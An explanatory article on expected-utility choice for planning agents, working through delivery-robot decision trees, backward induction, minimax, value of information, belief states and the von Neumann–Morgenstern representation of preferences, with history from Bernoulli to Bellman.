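# Choosing actions by a utility function over world states

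## What does a planning agent do when it chooses an action?

Choosing by expected utility is a method for deciding under uncertainty. An agent (a person, an animal or a program that acts) lists its possible actions, predicts the results each could have, and scores each result by how good it is. It then takes the action with the highest average score, weighting each score by how likely the result is. Economists and philosophers use the method as a standard of rational choice, and AI textbooks also present it as a design for programs.

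The idea came out of gambling. In letters of 1654, Fermat and Pascal calculated with the expected amount of money, as Thoma recounts in *Decision Theory*. In the next century, Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently replaced money with utility, because the same sum can be worth more to one person than to another. Briggs repeats Bernoulli's example of a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing at even odds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The average payout is 10,000 ducats, so a rich man does well to buy the ticket for 9,000, but a pauper would be foolish to buy it at that price.

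### The parts of the machine

An *action* is anything the agent can do at the moment of choice. The *world model* is the agent's rule for assigning probabilities to what might follow each action. An *outcome* is whatever the agent scores. It is often a final *world state*, a description of the world at one moment, but it can also be a whole course of events. The *utility function* gives each outcome a real number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A *branch* is one action together with everything that may follow it according to the world model.

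Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *One-Off Decisions* gives the example of a delivery robot that has to reach the mail point and may fall down the stairs on the way. It can take the short route or a longer, safer one, and it can choose whether to wear pads, which add weight but soften a fall. That makes four combined actions, each of which can end with or without an accident, so there are eight outcomes. Poole and Mackworth score them from 0 to 100. A quick arrival gets 100 without pads and 95 with them, and a fall on the short route with pads gets 35. If the chance of a fall on the short route is, say, one in ten, taking that route with pads has an average score of 0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 95 = 89.

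That average is the *expected utility* of the action. In general, for an action a and possible outcomes o,

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability that the world model gives to outcome o if the agent does a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The agent computes EU for every available action and picks the action with the largest value. If several tie, any of them will do.

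The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worked a smaller case in a blog post on means and ends. In Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), a man's sister has pneumonia, and he can give her penicillin or not. There are two outcomes: she lives, with utility 1, or she dies, with utility 0. With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, without it 0.3. So

EU(give penicillin) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

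EU(withhold penicillin) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

and the agent gives the penicillin.

The probabilities and the utilities have separate roles, and either can be wrong while the other is right. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. A drone with the goal of delivering pizza is still dangerous if its map labels a highway as the delivery address, because it will set the pizza down in traffic.

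The description of an outcome must include everything the agent cares about, because in Yudkowsky's scheme actions lead to outcomes but outcomes don't lead to anything further. Suppose that saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. The brother would then withhold the penicillin, but he could still value her life for itself. Yudkowsky treats "she lives, and then a black hole swallows the Earth" as one outcome with its own (very low) utility. Thoma cites a test from the philosopher James Joyce: if adding some circumstance to an outcome would make the agent like it more or less, the description was too short. No real agent passes this test. J Thomas, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that the sister's kidneys will pass the penicillin into the sewers, where it favours resistant bacteria, and that people leave out such effects unless they have learned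 to consider them.

### Utility belongs to outcomes, expected utility to actions

Both quantities are real numbers, so they are easy to confuse. Yudkowsky compares them to wind speed and temperature, which are different things even though both can be written as numbers. In programming terms, the two quantities have different types, and a strict language would not allow converting one into the other.

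He is this pedantic because of an argument about motives. A philosopher claims that everyone is selfish, and that a mother who helps her son really wants the happy belief that he is doing well. Someone objects that she might die pushing him out of the path of a truck, which would not make her happy. The philosopher answers that she would still be choosing what she valued most, because of the feeling of importance she attached to it.

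Yudkowsky calls this a type error. The philosopher first made a claim about outcomes, that the mother's utility function depends only on her own state of mind. Such a mother would be indifferent between a living son and a dead one as long as she felt the same either way, so she would be unlikely to die for him. The philosopher's second answer is about the action, and is only that pushing had the highest expected utility. That is true of the chosen action for every agent that follows the rule, whatever it values, so we can't infer from it what she wanted.

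The philosopher could reply that perhaps the mother expected a last instant of glory and gave that instant an enormous utility. This claim has the right type because it is about outcomes again. It is also a factual claim about what went on in her head, so it needs evidence.

The trouble is partly historical, because Bentham and Mill did mean pleasure by "utility". Thoma notes that on their reading the rule would make true altruism irrational. Modern writers who think of utility as something real in the mind usually take it to be strength of desire, and a person can strongly desire somebody else's happiness. The rule itself doesn't restrict what an agent values. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states that, for agents in general, maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

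### Where means get their value

Yudkowsky's post opens with someone who wants chocolate. They pocket their car keys because they need them to get into the car and drive to the supermarket, which has chocolate. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. They take the keys back out of their pocket, though they like chocolate as much as before.

Chocolate has *terminal value* in this story because the utility function scores it directly. The keys have *instrumental value* because the agent wants them for what they lead to. Instrumental value depends on the world model's predictions and changes whenever they do. In the penicillin case, if the brother became convinced that penicillin makes pneumonia worse, the two chances of survival would swap while the utilities stayed at 1 and 0. Giving penicillin would then score 0.3 and withholding it 0.9, so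 he would fight to keep the syringe away from her.

Strictly speaking, the four-part scheme does not include instrumental values, because it links actions directly to outcomes. They appear once the world model includes intermediate events. If some condition B reliably leads to C, however B came about, an agent that wants C can first look for a B and then for an action that produces it. Giving B its own value saves calculation, but it misleads the agent when B doesn't lead to C. Getting into the car is usually a good step towards reaching the supermarket, but not if the agent does it by ripping the door off with a steam shovel. In such cases, the agent has to drop the stored value and recalculate expected utility.

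A designer therefore does not need to write every useful thing into the utility function. An agent that cared only about its number of descendants would still eat, provided its world model connected starvation with having no descendants. Yudkowsky mentions people who mistakenly think such an agent would starve unless it also had a terminal value for eating. Disagreements between people can likewise be about values or about predictions. Two people who disagree about a gun ban may give crime the same low utility and differ only in how they predict a ban would affect it.

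One commenter under the post doubted that anything is really terminal. A chess program looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, which are "terminal" only because the calculation ended there. For people the game never ends, so perhaps all value is instrumental and "terminal" only marks where someone stopped calculating. Another commenter replied that for a chess player the terminal positions are wins, losses and draws. The reply seems right about the definition, because a mid-game score is an estimate of how the game will turn out and can prove wrong, while a win is a final outcome. The doubt about people is harder to dismiss, because for most of what people want, nobody has specified which outcomes are final.

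### Rules, habits and yes-or-no goals

Many agents do without some of these parts. AI courses sort agents much as Russell and Norvig (1995) do in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, and lecture slides from George Mason University show the types as diagrams. The simplest type is a reflex agent, which uses condition–action rules to go directly from what it perceives to what it does. A goal-based agent adds a prediction of what the world will be like if it takes a given action. A utility-based agent adds a measure of how good that would be.

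*Alex's Notes*, a set of study notes, illustrates the first step with braking. A reflex driver brakes at red lights because it has a rule for them, while a goal-based driver brakes because no other available action avoids a crash. Both stop in the same way, but the goal-based driver is easier to redirect because giving it a new goal changes its behaviour without a new set of rules.

Habits can look very much like planning. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes a program that has learned to play Pong by repeating whatever won before. It may contain no forecast of what happens if the paddle moves left, but its moves still tend to win as long as the game stays the same. Arbital also gives the example of natural selection, which has no model of the future but produces organisms that look designed for reproduction. The difference from planning shows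 when circumstances change. After humans began to use birth control, their genes still reflected the conditions of the ancestral environment, whereas the chocolate buyer adjusted after a single radio bulletin.

A yes-or-no goal limits an agent in a different way. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) describe goals as a crude distinction between happy and unhappy states. If the delivery robot's goal is just to reach the mail point, a quick arrival and a slow one both count as success, and the robot has no way to decide how much delay a safer route is worth. The brother in Yudkowsky's example is an agent of this kind. His only utilities are 1 and 0, so his expected utility equals the probability that his sister lives. The utility function becomes useful when there are at least three outcomes and the middle one must be given a value between the best and the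 worst.

### Computing with utilities and being described by them

The agent described so far actually calculates expected utility, but much of decision theory doesn't require this. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* presents expected utility as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures. On this view, rational decision makers need only act as if they maximise expected utility, and they need not even have the concept.

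*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives two cases in which a person's choices don't reveal what he wants. In the first, someone receives the files of two candidates, A and B, stacked alphabetically, and chooses A. An observer concludes that he prefers A, but he never opened the files and always takes the one on top, so he would have chosen B if the pile had been reversed. In the second, a person has a clear utility function that expresses his desires, but a fault in his "operating system" makes him behave so as to minimise it. His choices are perfectly consistent and maximise a function, but that function ranks outcomes in the opposite order to his desires.

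Thoma distinguishes two views of utility. Realists hold that it is a psychological quantity that exists whether or not the agent acts on it, while constructivists hold that it is only a convenient way to represent preferences. Her example is a choice between a year on a boat and staying at home. The boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy, and the year has a utility of 200 if it is and 20 if it isn't, which averages to 110. Staying at home has a utility of 100. For a realist, these numbers are strengths of desire that the chooser might find by introspection, and she can learn something new by calculating the average. For a constructivist, the numbers exist only because she already prefers the boat, so they cannot give her a reason to choose it. Constructivists instead advise her to keep her preferences consistent.

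A planning agent in the full sense computes which action to take. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) requires any agent to be able to build a world model, use it to evaluate alternative actions, and reliably perform the one with the highest expected utility. That may be too strict for ordinary usage. Levine thinks of agency as a matter of degree, with a thermostat low on the scale and a chess engine, which plans many moves ahead, above it. But the distinction matters in practice. If an agent computes its choices, one can change its utility function or world model and work out which action will follow. One can accurately enough describe a thermostat as preferring 20 degrees, but it contains no forecast to correct.

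### What the rule takes for granted

The agent needs a number for each outcome, because a ranking from best to worst is not enough to choose an action. Briggs illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, so the agent's preferences must be rich enough to determine them.

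The agent also needs a way to work back from the utilities of outcomes to a value for its first action. Yudkowsky lets a single "action" stand for an entire plan, but the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. A human planner who sees that a plan begins with shooting himself in the foot rejects every plan that begins that way. He couldn't do this with a flat list of complete plans, because the list doesn't separate out their first steps.

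Choosing the action with the highest score also requires that a highest score exist. One always does when there are finitely many actions with finite scores, though several actions may tie for it. With infinitely many actions, there may be no highest score, because for every action there may be another that scores higher.

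## How do the values of final states determine the first action?

A delivery robot has to take a parcel across a river, by either the highway or a side road. The highway is clear with probability 0.8 and jammed with probability 0.2, and the robot finds out which only when it gets there. If the highway is clear, the robot can drive direct or make a detour. If it is jammed, the robot can wait or turn back with the parcel. The side road ends at a fork, where the robot can try an old bridge, which goes well or badly with equal probability, or take a ferry, whose outcome is certain. The numbers below are the utilities of the final states.

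```
start
├── highway
│     ├── clear (0.8):   direct = 10   or   detour = 7
│     └── jammed (0.2):  wait = 2      or   turn back = 4
└── side road
      ├── bridge:  12 (0.5)  or  3 (0.5), by chance
      └── ferry:   8
```

The utilities are at the ends of the tree, but the robot has to choose at the start. It uses *backward induction*, working out its last choices first and moving towards the start, so it works out each choice knowing what the later ones are worth.

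On a clear highway the robot would go direct, because 10 is more than 7, so a clear highway is worth 10. In a jam it would turn back, so a jam is worth 4. At the fork, the bridge is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.5 and the ferry 8. The robot would take the ferry, and the side road is worth 8. Only the first choice is left:

highway = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8

side road = 8

The robot takes the highway. Trees of this kind usually have squares where the agent chooses and circles where the outcome depends on chance, as in *One-Off Decisions*. The robot gives each square the largest value among its outgoing branches, and each circle the average value of its outgoing branches, weighted by probability.

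The calculation produces a *policy*, a rule that specifies the robot's action in every situation it may meet. The policy includes "take the ferry", although a robot that follows it never reaches the fork. The robot had to work out the choice there to know what the side road was worth.

The final state with the highest value, 12, is on the side road, which the robot doesn't take. That value doesn't affect the first action because the robot would choose the ferry at the fork, and the 12 is across the bridge. The value would have to exceed 13 for the robot to prefer the bridge, and 14.6 for it to change its first action. The chance of a clear highway matters more. If that chance fell below two thirds, the highway would be worth less than 8 and the robot would take the side road.

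We can check the answer by listing every complete plan. Each plan must give a second step for everything the robot might find after its first. The four plans that begin with the highway average 8.8, 8.4, 6.4 and 6, and the two that begin with the side road average 8 and 7.5. The best plan, which averages 8.8, is the one that backward induction found.

Such lists soon become too long to use. Suppose an agent has two actions at each of ten steps, and each action has two possible results. It then has 2¹⁰²³ conditional plans, a number with 308 digits, while the tree has only about a million final states. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), the mathematician Richard Bellman wrote that the size of these lists "occasionally makes even a modern computing machine cringe". He blamed this on asking for too much information. An agent doesn't need to decide in advance what it will do at every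 stage, as long as it has a rule that gives the right decision for whatever state it is in.

### Certainty, chance and an opponent

Averaging is the right way to treat the circles if chance really decides what happens there. The same tree gives other answers under other assumptions:

| What decides at the circles | Highway | Side road | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot itself | 10 | 12 | side road |
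| Chance | 8.8 | 8 | highway |
| An opponent | 4 | 8 | side road |

In a world without chance, every action has exactly one result, and the agent can reach any final state by choosing the right sequence of actions. It can pick the best final state and trace the path back to the start. The top row of the table shows what would happen if the robot could decide whether the highway is clear and how the bridge turns out. It would head for the final state worth 12. In the real tree, chance decides both, and a robot that planned as if it controlled them would drive to the bridge and get 7.5 on average.

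Now suppose that an opponent who wants the robot to do badly controls the traffic and the bridge, and acts after seeing which way the robot goes. The opponent would jam the highway, and the robot could then do no better than turn back for 4. On the bridge the opponent would limit the robot to 3, but nobody can interfere with the ferry. The robot therefore carries back the smallest number at each circle instead of the average, and it takes the side road. This is the *minimax* rule, which chess programs also use.

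A robot that mistakes ordinary traffic for an enemy loses 0.8 of utility on average, because it settles for 8 when it could have had 8.8. If there is an enemy and the robot uses averages, it expects 8.8 but gets 4.

The minimax rule needs less information than averaging does. It uses no probabilities, and only the order of the utilities matters, because maxima and minima pass the utility of some final state up the tree unchanged. A chess player needs to know that a win is better than a draw and a draw better than a loss, but not by how much. Averages also depend on the size of the gaps between utilities, as in the earlier choice of whether to take an umbrella.

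Some problems combine all of these operations. Bellman gives the example of a "game of survival", in which players A and B start with sums of money x and y and play the same game repeatedly until one is ruined. Each player's winnings in a round come from the other. Let f(x, y) be the probability that A ruins B when both play as well as possible. In each round A chooses a move to make f large, and B chooses one to make it small. Neither sees the other's move beforehand, so each may do best to choose a probability for each move and then pick one at random. The equation for f therefore contains a maximum, a minimum and an average over the possible pairs of moves.

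### The recursion and why it works

The procedure for the tree works for any problem with a fixed last step, T. Write u(s) for the utility of ending in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The *value* of a state, V_t(s), is the expected utility of acting as well as possible from s at step t on. Then

V_T(s) = u(s)

V_t(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{t+1}(s′)

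At the last step, a state's value is its utility. At any earlier step, the agent averages the values of the states that each action may lead to, and the largest average becomes the current state's value. The best action in that state is the one with the largest average. In the robot's tree, T is 2. The values at step 1 are 10 for the clear highway, 4 for the jam and 8 for the fork, and the value at step 0 is 8.8.

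The formula assumes that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which is the *Markov* property. If they also depend on the past, the description of the state has to include the relevant history. The formula also scores only the final state, and rewards collected along the way would add a term to the second line.

When many branches lead to the same state, the agent needs to calculate that state's value only once per step. With 100 possible states, two actions and ten steps, it calculates 2,000 averages, however many paths pass through those states.

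We still need to prove that V_t(s) is the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve from state s at step t. The proof is also by induction backward from the final step.

At step T there is nothing left to choose. The agent gets u(s), which is V_T(s), so the claim is true there.

Suppose the claim is true for step t + 1. Take any policy, and let a be the action it picks in state s at step t. The world moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and from there the policy's expected utility is at most V_{t+1}(s′). Its expected utility from s is therefore at most Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{t+1}(s′). This sum can't exceed V_t(s), which is the largest such sum over all actions. To achieve V_t(s), the agent picks an action with the largest sum, sees which s′ it has reached, and continues with a policy that achieves V_{t+1}(s′). So the claim is also true for step t and, by the same argument,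 for every earlier step.

Choosing actions at random can't give a higher expected utility than choosing the action with the largest sum, because the expected utility of a random choice is an average of the sums for the different actions, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. Remembering the route to s doesn't help either, because the Markov assumption means that the route doesn't affect what happens after s.

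The proof relies on a property of averages: improving what follows one branch never makes the total worse. Other ways of scoring a plan can lack this property. For example, a robot that has to use the highway might score a plan by its average utility minus three times the standard deviation. Going direct when the road is clear and turning back when it is jammed has an average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 2.4, so it scores 1.6. Replacing "direct" with "detour" lowers the average to 6.4 but halves the standard deviation, which raises the score to 2.8. The robot would therefore plan to take the detour on a clear road, because that brings the good result closer to the bad one. But once it was on the clear road, with no uncertainty left, it would score going direct at 10 and the detour at 7. Backward induction uses these later scores, so it would choose going direct and miss the plan that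 scores best at the start.

Bellman called the property behind the recursion the *principle of optimality*: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state it led to. Strictly, this is guaranteed only for states that the policy may reach. A policy that sends the robot down the highway but would choose the bridge at the fork also averages 8.8, because the robot never gets to the fork. Backward induction finds a policy that is optimal even in the states it would never reach.

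A rule for the current state can be much simpler than the calculation behind it. In another of Bellman's examples, somebody owns two gold mines and one machine. Each time the machine works in a mine, it either digs out a fixed fraction of the gold there or breaks for good, and the chance of a breakdown differs between the mines. The owner wants to dig as much gold as possible, on average, before the machine breaks. The best policy is to send the machine to the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss, so the owner doesn't have to plan the sequence of visits. But Bellman adds that Karlin and Shapiro had found a counterexample to this rule in a more complicated process, so in general the agent can't avoid the recursion.

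### From chess to dynamic programming

Mathematicians first studied the value of a position in games. In a 1912 lecture, printed in 1913, Ernst Zermelo asked whether one could define the value of a chess position, and the best move in it, without psychological notions such as a "perfect player". *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) includes an English translation.

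Zermelo considered sets of possible continuations from a given position, all ending in a win for White within r moves. Wherever Black could have moved differently, the set must also contain a continuation in which Black makes that other move. White can force a win within r moves exactly when a nonempty set of this kind exists. Zermelo used similar sets to define how long White can avoid losing. On his account, either one player can force a win from a given position or both can force at least a draw. He left open which of these is true of the opening position, and remarked that chess would no longer really be a game if someone found out.

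Schwalbe and Walker found no backward induction in Zermelo's paper, although modern authors often credit it with the first use of the method. Zermelo was mainly interested in how long a forced win can take, and he argued that it never takes more moves than there are positions. If it did, some position would occur twice, and White could have won sooner by playing at the first occurrence as at the second. Dénes Kőnig pointed out that this argument was incomplete, since Black might not reply the same way both times.

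Zermelo's repair, which Kőnig printed in 1927, comes much closer to backward induction. *Introduction to Zermerlo’s 1913 and 1927b* (Larson, 2008) explains how the proof sorts the positions where White is to move by the exact number of moves White needs to force a win. If White needs r moves from some position, then after White's best move Black has a reply that leads to a position where White needs r − 1. No number below the largest can be missing, so the largest can't exceed the number of positions.

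László Kalmár, another Hungarian mathematician, went further in a paper of 1928–29. As Schwalbe and Walker describe it, he defined the winning positions of player A as the smallest set that satisfies two conditions. A position belongs to the set if A is to move and can move into the set, and also if B is to move and every move leads into the set. Schwalbe and Walker don't count this as backward induction, because Kalmár defines the whole set at once. But if positions in the set have the value 1 and all others 0, his conditions take the maximum value of the next positions when A moves and the minimum when B does, just as the robot does when it faces an opponent.

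The earliest proof by backward induction that Schwalbe and Walker could find is in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Von Neumann and Morgenstern use induction to analyze games with perfect information, in which players see all earlier moves, and apply the result to chess. According to Larson, the book does not mention Zermelo's paper.

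Bellman brought the method to problems with a single decision maker. His 1954 paper lists uses such as planning production lines, scheduling patients at a clinic and stocking department stores. In its basic case, as in this section, the decision maker wants to maximise some function of the final state. Bellman first writes the equation for a world without chance, where it contains only a maximum. He then adds chance by replacing the next state's value with the average value of the states that might come next. In the preface to *Dynamic Programming* (1957), he explains that "dynamic programming" is a name coined for the theory of multi-stage decisions.

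### Looking before choosing

In the recursion, the agent sees its new state before it chooses again, which can greatly increase the payoff it expects. Suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the agent bets on which it is. A correct bet pays 10 and a wrong one pays 0. An agent that has to bet before lifting the cup expects 5 from either bet, but if it may lift the cup first, it always wins 10.

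bet first: max(0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10) = 5

look first: 0.5 × max(10, 0) + 0.5 × max(0, 10) = 10

The two lines differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. Looking first can never give the lower number, because the agent can still make the bet it would have made without looking, so it does at least as well in each state. This assumes that looking is free and doesn't change the payoffs. If looking has a cost, the agent should pay at most the difference between the two numbers, which is 5 here.

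Suppose the robot can get a perfectly reliable traffic report before it sets off. If the highway is clear, it takes the highway and gets 10. If there is a jam, it takes the side road and gets 8. The average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, compared with 8.8 without the report, so the report is worth 0.8. It has this value only because it can change which road the robot takes. If the side road led to at most 3, the robot would take the highway even in a jam, and the report would be worth nothing.

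Information that arrives later can also change the first action. If a sign at the fork showed whether the bridge would turn out well or badly, the robot would cross for 12 in the good case and take the ferry for 8 in the bad one, which would make the side road worth 10. This is more than the highway's 8.8, so the robot would now set off down the side road, even though the roads are the same as before. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth's textbook, makes the general point that what an agent should do now depends on what it will do later, which depends on what it will observe before then.

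The order of moves matters even more against an opponent. If the opponent places the coin after seeing the agent's bet, the agent gets 0. If the agent sees the coin before betting, it gets 10. If neither sees the other's move, the agent can choose its bet by tossing a coin of its own, for an expected payoff of 5 whatever the opponent does.

### Beliefs in place of states

Often the agent never learns exactly what state it is in. *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* (Poole, 1996) describes a robot that wants to get into a laboratory without knowing whether the door is locked or where the key is. Its key sensor sometimes reports a key that isn't there and sometimes misses one that is. The robot can't use a plan such as "if the key is here, pick it up", because it can't check the condition. Poole points out that a robot's actions can depend only on what it senses and remembers.

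The agent's memory could be a very long list of past actions and observations. The agent can replace this list with a *belief state*, the probability of each world state given those actions and observations. If the world has the Markov property, the agent should make the same decision after any two histories that lead to the same belief state.

After each action a and observation z, the agent updates its belief b to a new belief b′. It first uses the world model to predict where the action may have led, and then gives more weight to the states in which z was likely:

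b′(s′) = P(z | s′, a) · Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(z | b, a)

The denominator is the overall probability of observing z, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The recursion keeps its shape, with beliefs where the states used to be:

V_T(b) = Σ_s b(s) · u(s)

V_t(b) = max_a Σ_z P(z | b, a) · V_{t+1}(b′)

The same proof applies, because the agent always knows its own belief even when it doesn't know the state.

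Suppose the robot's traffic report is right only 90% of the time, whether the highway is clear or jammed. The probability of a "jammed" report is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. After such a report, the chance that the highway is clear drops from 0.8 to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. The highway is then worth about 5.8, so the robot takes the side road, which is worth 8. A "clear" report raises the chance to about 0.97, which makes the highway worth about 9.8. On average the robot gets 9.36, so the imperfect report is worth 0.56, compared with 0.8 for a perfect one.

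A report that is right only 60% of the time has no value to this robot, because the robot would take the highway whatever the report said. Even after a report of "jammed", the chance of a clear highway is still about 0.73, and the robot would choose differently only if that chance fell below two thirds.

A graph of the value of the robot's situation against p, its probability that the highway is clear, shows why. The line is flat at 8 until p reaches two thirds, because the robot would take the side road, and then rises straight to 10 at p = 1. A report moves p up or down, but the average of the possible new probabilities is still 0.8. With the 90% report, one new probability falls on the flat part and the other on the rising part. Because the line bends upwards between them, the average value is higher than the value at 0.8. With the 60% report, both fall on the rising part, which is straight,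 so the average value is the same as the value at 0.8.

The recursion therefore needs no special rule to favour gathering information. In Poole's framework, opening one's eyes, taking a biopsy or blowing up a parcel to see whether it was a bomb are ordinary actions that change the world so that the sensors give better evidence. An agent chooses such an action when the utility gained from better later decisions exceeds the utility lost by taking it.

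The calculation, however, gets much larger. The highway has two states, clear and jammed, but the robot's belief about it can be any number between 0 and 1. Backward induction still ends, because an agent with finitely many steps, actions and possible observations can reach only finitely many beliefs from a given starting belief. But different histories seldom lead to exactly the same belief, so merging branches saves far less computation than it did when many of them met in one state. With two actions and two possible observations at each of ten steps, the agent may again have to work back from about a million endpoints, even if the world has only two states.

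## When can preferences over outcomes be written as numbers?

The delivery robot's tree already had utilities at its ends, but anyone who has to supply such numbers usually starts only with judgements that one outcome is better than another. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, compare a person's preferences to the answers to a questionnaire about every pair of alternatives. The answers rank the alternatives but don't show how strongly the person prefers one to another.

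### Numbering a ranking

The answers form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. *Completeness* means that for any two outcomes A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, B at least as good as A, or both. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it finds A at least as good as C.

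If there are finitely many outcomes, we can assign each one the number of outcomes worse than it. In the robot's tree, waiting in the jam gets 0, a bad bridge crossing gets 1, and so on up to 6 for a good crossing.

This doesn't work for an infinite list, because infinitely many outcomes may be worse than a given one. *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture slides by Dean, goes through the list one outcome at a time. A new outcome that ties with an earlier one takes the same number. Any other outcome belongs above, below or between the earlier ones, and there is always a free number in the right place because there is another number between any two.

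When a set of outcomes is too large to list, a ranking of it may not fit any real-valued utility function. Suppose the robot prefers the parcel that arrives earlier, even if it is wet, and prefers a dry parcel to a wet one only when both arrive at the same moment. This ranking is called *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words in the same way, comparing the second letters only when the first letters match. If the arrival time can be any real number, no real-valued utility function fits the ranking. Debreu (1954), in *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function*, showed this for pairs of real numbers, and Dean proves it for the simpler case in which the second item has only two values.

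Suppose a utility function exists for these preferences. For each arrival time, the dry parcel has a higher utility than the wet one, so there is an interval between the two utilities. The intervals for different times don't overlap, because even a wet parcel at the earlier time has a higher utility than a dry one at the later time. Each interval contains a fraction, so every arrival time has a different fraction. But arrival times are real numbers, which can't all be put in a list, while fractions can. There are therefore too few fractions for every arrival time to have its own, so no such utility function exists.

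A ranking has a real-valued utility function exactly when there is a countable set of outcomes such that, whenever x is better than y, the set contains a z that is no better than x and no worse than y. The lexicographic ranking fails this condition because the set would have to include a parcel for every moment in time, and there are uncountably many moments.

If real quantities such as time and weight describe the outcomes, a continuous ranking can usually be written as numbers. A ranking is continuous if, whenever x₁, x₂, … approach x, y₁, y₂, … approach y, and each xₙ is at least as good as yₙ, x is also at least as good as y. The lexicographic robot's ranking is not continuous. It prefers a wet parcel that arrives earlier to a dry one, however small the difference, but prefers the dry parcel if both arrive at the same time. For a continuous ranking, Dean first assigns numbers to the points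 whose coordinates are all fractions. Every other point then gets the smallest number that is at least as large as the numbers of all the fractional points it is at least as good as.

Utilities also don't have to be real numbers, which Rizza notes are only the customary choice in a paper on non-Archimedean utility functions. A computer program doesn't face the problem, because it can store only finitely many different times. If the robot measures in whole seconds how early a parcel is, it can calculate the utility by doubling that number and adding 1 if the parcel is dry.

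### Three robots with one ranking

As with the umbrella, a ranking alone doesn't determine a choice between gambles. Suppose two more robots face the same tree and use the same probabilities as the original robot. They also rank the seven final states the same way, but one replaces each utility u with −1/u and the other replaces it with u³.

| Utility of a final state | Highway | Ferry | Bridge | Best plan |
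|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 8.8 | 8 | 7.5 | highway |
| −1/u | −0.13 | −0.125 | −0.208 | side road, then ferry |
| u³ | 812.8 | 512 | 877.5 | side road, then bridge |

For the highway, the second robot calculates 0.8 × (−1/10) + 0.2 × (−1/4) = −0.13, and the third calculates 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 64 = 812.8.

On a clear highway all three would go direct, and in a jam all three would turn back, because the outcome is then certain. They disagree about the earlier choices because the gaps between outcomes differ on their utility scales. On the −1/u scale, the step from 3 to 8 is about five times as large as the step from 8 to 12, so a bad crossing loses much more than a good one gains. On the u³ scale, the step from 8 to 12 is two and a half times as large as the step from 3 to 8, so the gamble is worth taking.

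### Measuring the gaps with lotteries

Asking the robots about gambles will reveal these differences, which asking about pairs of final states won't. Steele and Stefánsson (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, trace the method to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed it in 1926, and later to von Neumann and Morgenstern. A robot chooses between the ferry and a lottery that leads to the best final state (a good crossing) with probability p and otherwise to the worst (waiting in the jam). It prefers the lottery if p is 1 and the ferry if p is 0. The original robot is indifferent at p = 0.6, because 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8. The −1/u robot is indifferent at p = 0.9, and the u³ robot at about p = 0.29.

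Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such answers yield a utility function if the agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms. A lottery gives a probability to each of finitely many outcomes, and its prizes may be lotteries themselves. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B", A ~ B for indifference, and pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The axioms apply to all lotteries A, B and C:

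- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is a p from 0 to 1 for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses this version, with the possible histories of an artificial agent as the outcomes. The theorem also assumes that only the final probabilities matter, so a lottery over lotteries is as good as the simple lottery with the same overall chances. *Preferences and Utility*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, labels this assumption "no fun in gambling". If an agent enjoys gambling, its outcomes have to include that enjoyment.

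The proof uses the best outcome, b, and the worst outcome, w, as the ends of a scale. If the agent is indifferent between b and w, it is indifferent between all outcomes, and each can have utility 0. Otherwise, let u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between any other outcome o and some lottery that gives b with probability p and w otherwise. The utility of o is then defined as u(o) = p.

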